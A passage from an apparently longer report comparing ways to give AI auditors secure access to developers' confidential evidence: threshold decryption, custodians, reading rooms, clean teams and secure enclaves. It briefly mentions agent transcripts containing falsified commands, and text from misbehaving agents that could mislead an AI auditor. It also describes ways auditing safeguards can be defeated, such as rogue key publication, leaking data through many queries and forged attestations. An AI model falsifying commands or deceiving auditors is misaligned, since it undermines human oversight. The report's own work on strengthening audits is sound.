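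The servers could also encrypt the shares with ML-KEM, a post-quantum scheme, whereas MA-ABE has no practical post-quantum version. But enough servers must be running whenever someone opens a file, and an authority that turned hostile could block auditors who already had access.

Election systems use a related method, in which several trustees jointly hold the key that decrypts the votes. *REACTIVE*, by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, describes its simplest form. Suppose three custodians choose the secret numbers 3, 5 and 6 and publish g^3, g^5 and g^6. Anyone can multiply these to get the joint public key, g^14. To encrypt a file key M, the developer picks a random number r and publishes g^r and M · g^(14r). Each custodian raises g^r to the power of their own secret number, and the auditor multiplies the three results to get g^(14r), then divides it out to recover M, without anyone needing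 to know the joint secret key, 14.

The last custodian to publish a public key can cheat. After seeing g^3 and g^5, they choose 10 and publish g^10 divided by both. The joint public key is then g^10, so they can open every file alone. Requiring all custodians to prove that they know the exponent behind their own public key prevents this, because the cheat can't do so without knowing the 3 and the 5.

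If decryption requires every custodian's key, one lost key locks everyone out. Schneier, in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reports that the leading association of academic cryptographers had to cancel an online election in 2025 because one of its three trustees had lost a key. The association then switched to requiring only two of the three keys. If each custodian has an independent 5% chance of losing a key, this change cuts the chance of a lockout from 14.3% to 0.7%. But if each also has an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, it raises the chance that corrupt custodians can open files secretly from 0.01% to 0.7%.

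Custodians may also offer less protection than their number suggests. Benaloh and colleagues observe that election trustees rarely have the expertise to act independently and often just press the buttons they are told to. They also typically run the same software, so one flaw could expose all their keys. An audit custodian faced with 1,300 requests for transcripts would probably approve them in bulk.

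The previous section applied transparent decryption to issuing attribute keys. It can also be applied to opening files, where it automates the checks and leaves evidence each time someone opens one. Because the trustee programs run each time, they can also block a dismissed auditor immediately. However, the log records only that a file was opened, not what the auditor later reads or copies.

### Reading rooms and clean teams

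A supervised reading room keeps the evidence on the developer's or a neutral host's computers. Staff can check who enters, record which documents they open, and end their access by closing their account or refusing them entry. This offers the best protection against bulk copying by an authorized reader, which file encryption can't prevent.

A reading room without good software would be almost useless for large collections. Three people reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 2.2 million words in six days. A single transcript from the OpenAI investigation might be that long. The investigators needed AI agents to read the rest, and an auditor in a reading room would also depend on the host for such tools. If the developer supplies them, it might see the auditor's questions.

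Companies planning a merger face a similar problem. They need to compare prices, customers and costs before the deal closes, but if it falls through they will still be competitors. They often appoint a clean team, usually outside advisers or staff kept away from commercial decisions, to read both companies' data and pass on only agreed summaries. Brundage and colleagues cite guides to this practice in their proposal for AI auditing.

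An AI clean team could read one developer's raw transcripts and give a wider group of auditors a report that omits dangerous details. This would suit pathogen transcripts, because few people would need to see them. But the wider group would have to trust the team's report.

### Testing inside secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its own memory, so that even the computer's operator shouldn't be able to read it. The chip holds a secret key from the factory and uses it to sign a fingerprint of the running software. A developer and an auditor can both check this signed fingerprint, called an attestation, before sending in anything confidential.

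*Attestable Audits* tested this with a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on Amazon's enclaves. The enclave produces a single overall result and publishes an attestation that ties that result to fingerprints of the model and the test. A customer can later check that the model answering their questions is the one the auditor tested.

The researchers ran three tests of 500 prompts each and compared the cost with ordinary computers.

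| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | Graphics processor (GPU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. The enclave costs 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor and 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction says the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but by the paper's own prices that is the ratio between the ordinary processor and the GPU. Most of the extra cost comes from running without a GPU. Accuracy was lower mainly because the researchers had to compress the model to fit it into memory.

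Enclaves that include GPUs are much faster. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot by OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, with Anthropic and the UK's AI institute. They used GPT-2 (an old open model) and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of confidential material. Each side could inspect a fake version of the other's material, and both had to approve the code before it ran. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the data and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

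*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes two pilots in 2026 that used real secrets. In one, the auditing non-profit AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry consortium. In the other, Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or answers. For both pilots, the paper cites an earlier measurement that put the GPU enclave's computing overhead below 5%. Legal agreements and code review still took a lot of work.

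The 2026 pilot also required the evaluators to trust Google. An enclave is supposed to be secure unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude, but Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, and its services signed and checked the attestation. Some of Google's code stayed private, so the evaluators could not confirm that none of it could send their questions out, a risk AVERI knew about and accepted.

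Gloria Z's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026) points out that someone with physical access to a machine may be able to extract its keys, and that anyone who controls a chip maker's signing keys can forge attestations. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, adds that enclaves are very difficult to use securely and lack mature software. *Attestable Audits* notes that running the same test on chips from several makers makes the result more believable, but a flaw in any one of them could leak the data.

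Most of this work concerns tests of a model, which produce new evidence. To examine existing evidence, an auditor could send a program into an enclave that holds the developer's transcripts. The program might count the transcripts that contain falsified commands and return only the total. A count between 0 and 1,300 reveals at most 11 bits, about as much information as two letters of text. But a dishonest auditor could smuggle out about a page of text with a thousand such programs, so someone has to limit the number of results. An honest auditor who can't read the transcripts may never think to ask about falsified commands.

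*Auditor in a box* discusses putting a trusted AI model in the sealed environment to read private material and release only its conclusion. The model could answer questions that are hard to write as a program. However, the auditor would have to trust the model's judgement, and text written by misbehaving agents might mislead the model.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, would let auditors study a model's internal computations without seeing its weights. It combines an enclave with a standard measurement interface and a checkpoint that limits what leaves the enclave. According to the proposal, the enclave technology is ready for use, but nobody has yet built and tested the measurement interface. There are early signs that this could work. Tinfoil (2026), which sells enclave services, reports that the think tank Pour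 Demain has shown it is feasible to use an open-source tool for studying models' internals inside enclaves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still finds a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what developers have put in place.

### Combining several protections

A developer could encrypt its evidence with MA-ABE and store it behind a server that logs each download and can cut off someone's access. The encryption would stop the server's operator from reading the files. With the 5% chance of corruption assumed earlier, an outsider's chance of reading File 3 falls from 5% to 0.25%, because both the accreditation body and the server must be corrupt. But if each also has a 5% chance of failing to serve an honest auditor, the chance that the auditor is locked out rises from 5% to 9.75%.

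The log in this arrangement doesn't record when auditors read copies they have already downloaded. The server can close part of this gap by acting as the gatekeeper described earlier, holding one of the two numbers that make up each file key. Anyone opening a file for the first time, even from a downloaded copy, would then need to send the server a request, which it logs. The server should send its number only over post-quantum connections, or a thief could record the traffic and decrypt it later with a quantum computer. Giving the number to two operators, either of whom could release it, would make it harder for one of them to block an audit, but both would have to refuse a dismissed auditor's requests to keep that auditor from opening more files.

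An access server can also work with an enclave. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* describes rules that can require all of several conditions, or any one of them, before a server releases a key to a protected machine. A developer could use such rules to release the key for pathogen transcripts only to an enclave running approved analysis software. The enclave would hide the raw text from the auditor, and the server would record each release. This would be excessive for summary scores, which the developer could encrypt to named auditors.

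The table compares each arrangement used alone. It leaves out the developer, which already has the evidence, and authorized readers who pass on what they have read.

| Arrangement | Who could read without permission? | Can access to unopened files end at once? | Does it log readings? | Can it serve future auditors? | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA-ABE | Anyone helped by enough corrupt authorities | No | No | Yes, without the developer | Research software |
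| Named auditors | Anyone who steals a named auditor's private key | No | No | Only if someone who can open the files adds them | Standardised |
| Access server | The operator, or anyone who hacks or compels it | Yes | Yes, if the operator is honest | Yes, if the operator agrees | In wide use |
| Joint custodians | Anyone helped by enough corrupt custodians | Yes | Yes, unless enough custodians are corrupt | Yes, if enough custodians agree | Key splitting is available in products; transparent decryption is less mature |
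| Reading room or clean team | The host, or an intruder | Yes | Yes, if the host keeps records | Yes, if the host agrees | Long established |
| Secure enclave | Anyone who breaks the hardware or forges an attestation | Yes | It can record each approved program | Yes, if the data's owner agrees | Pilots for AI audits |
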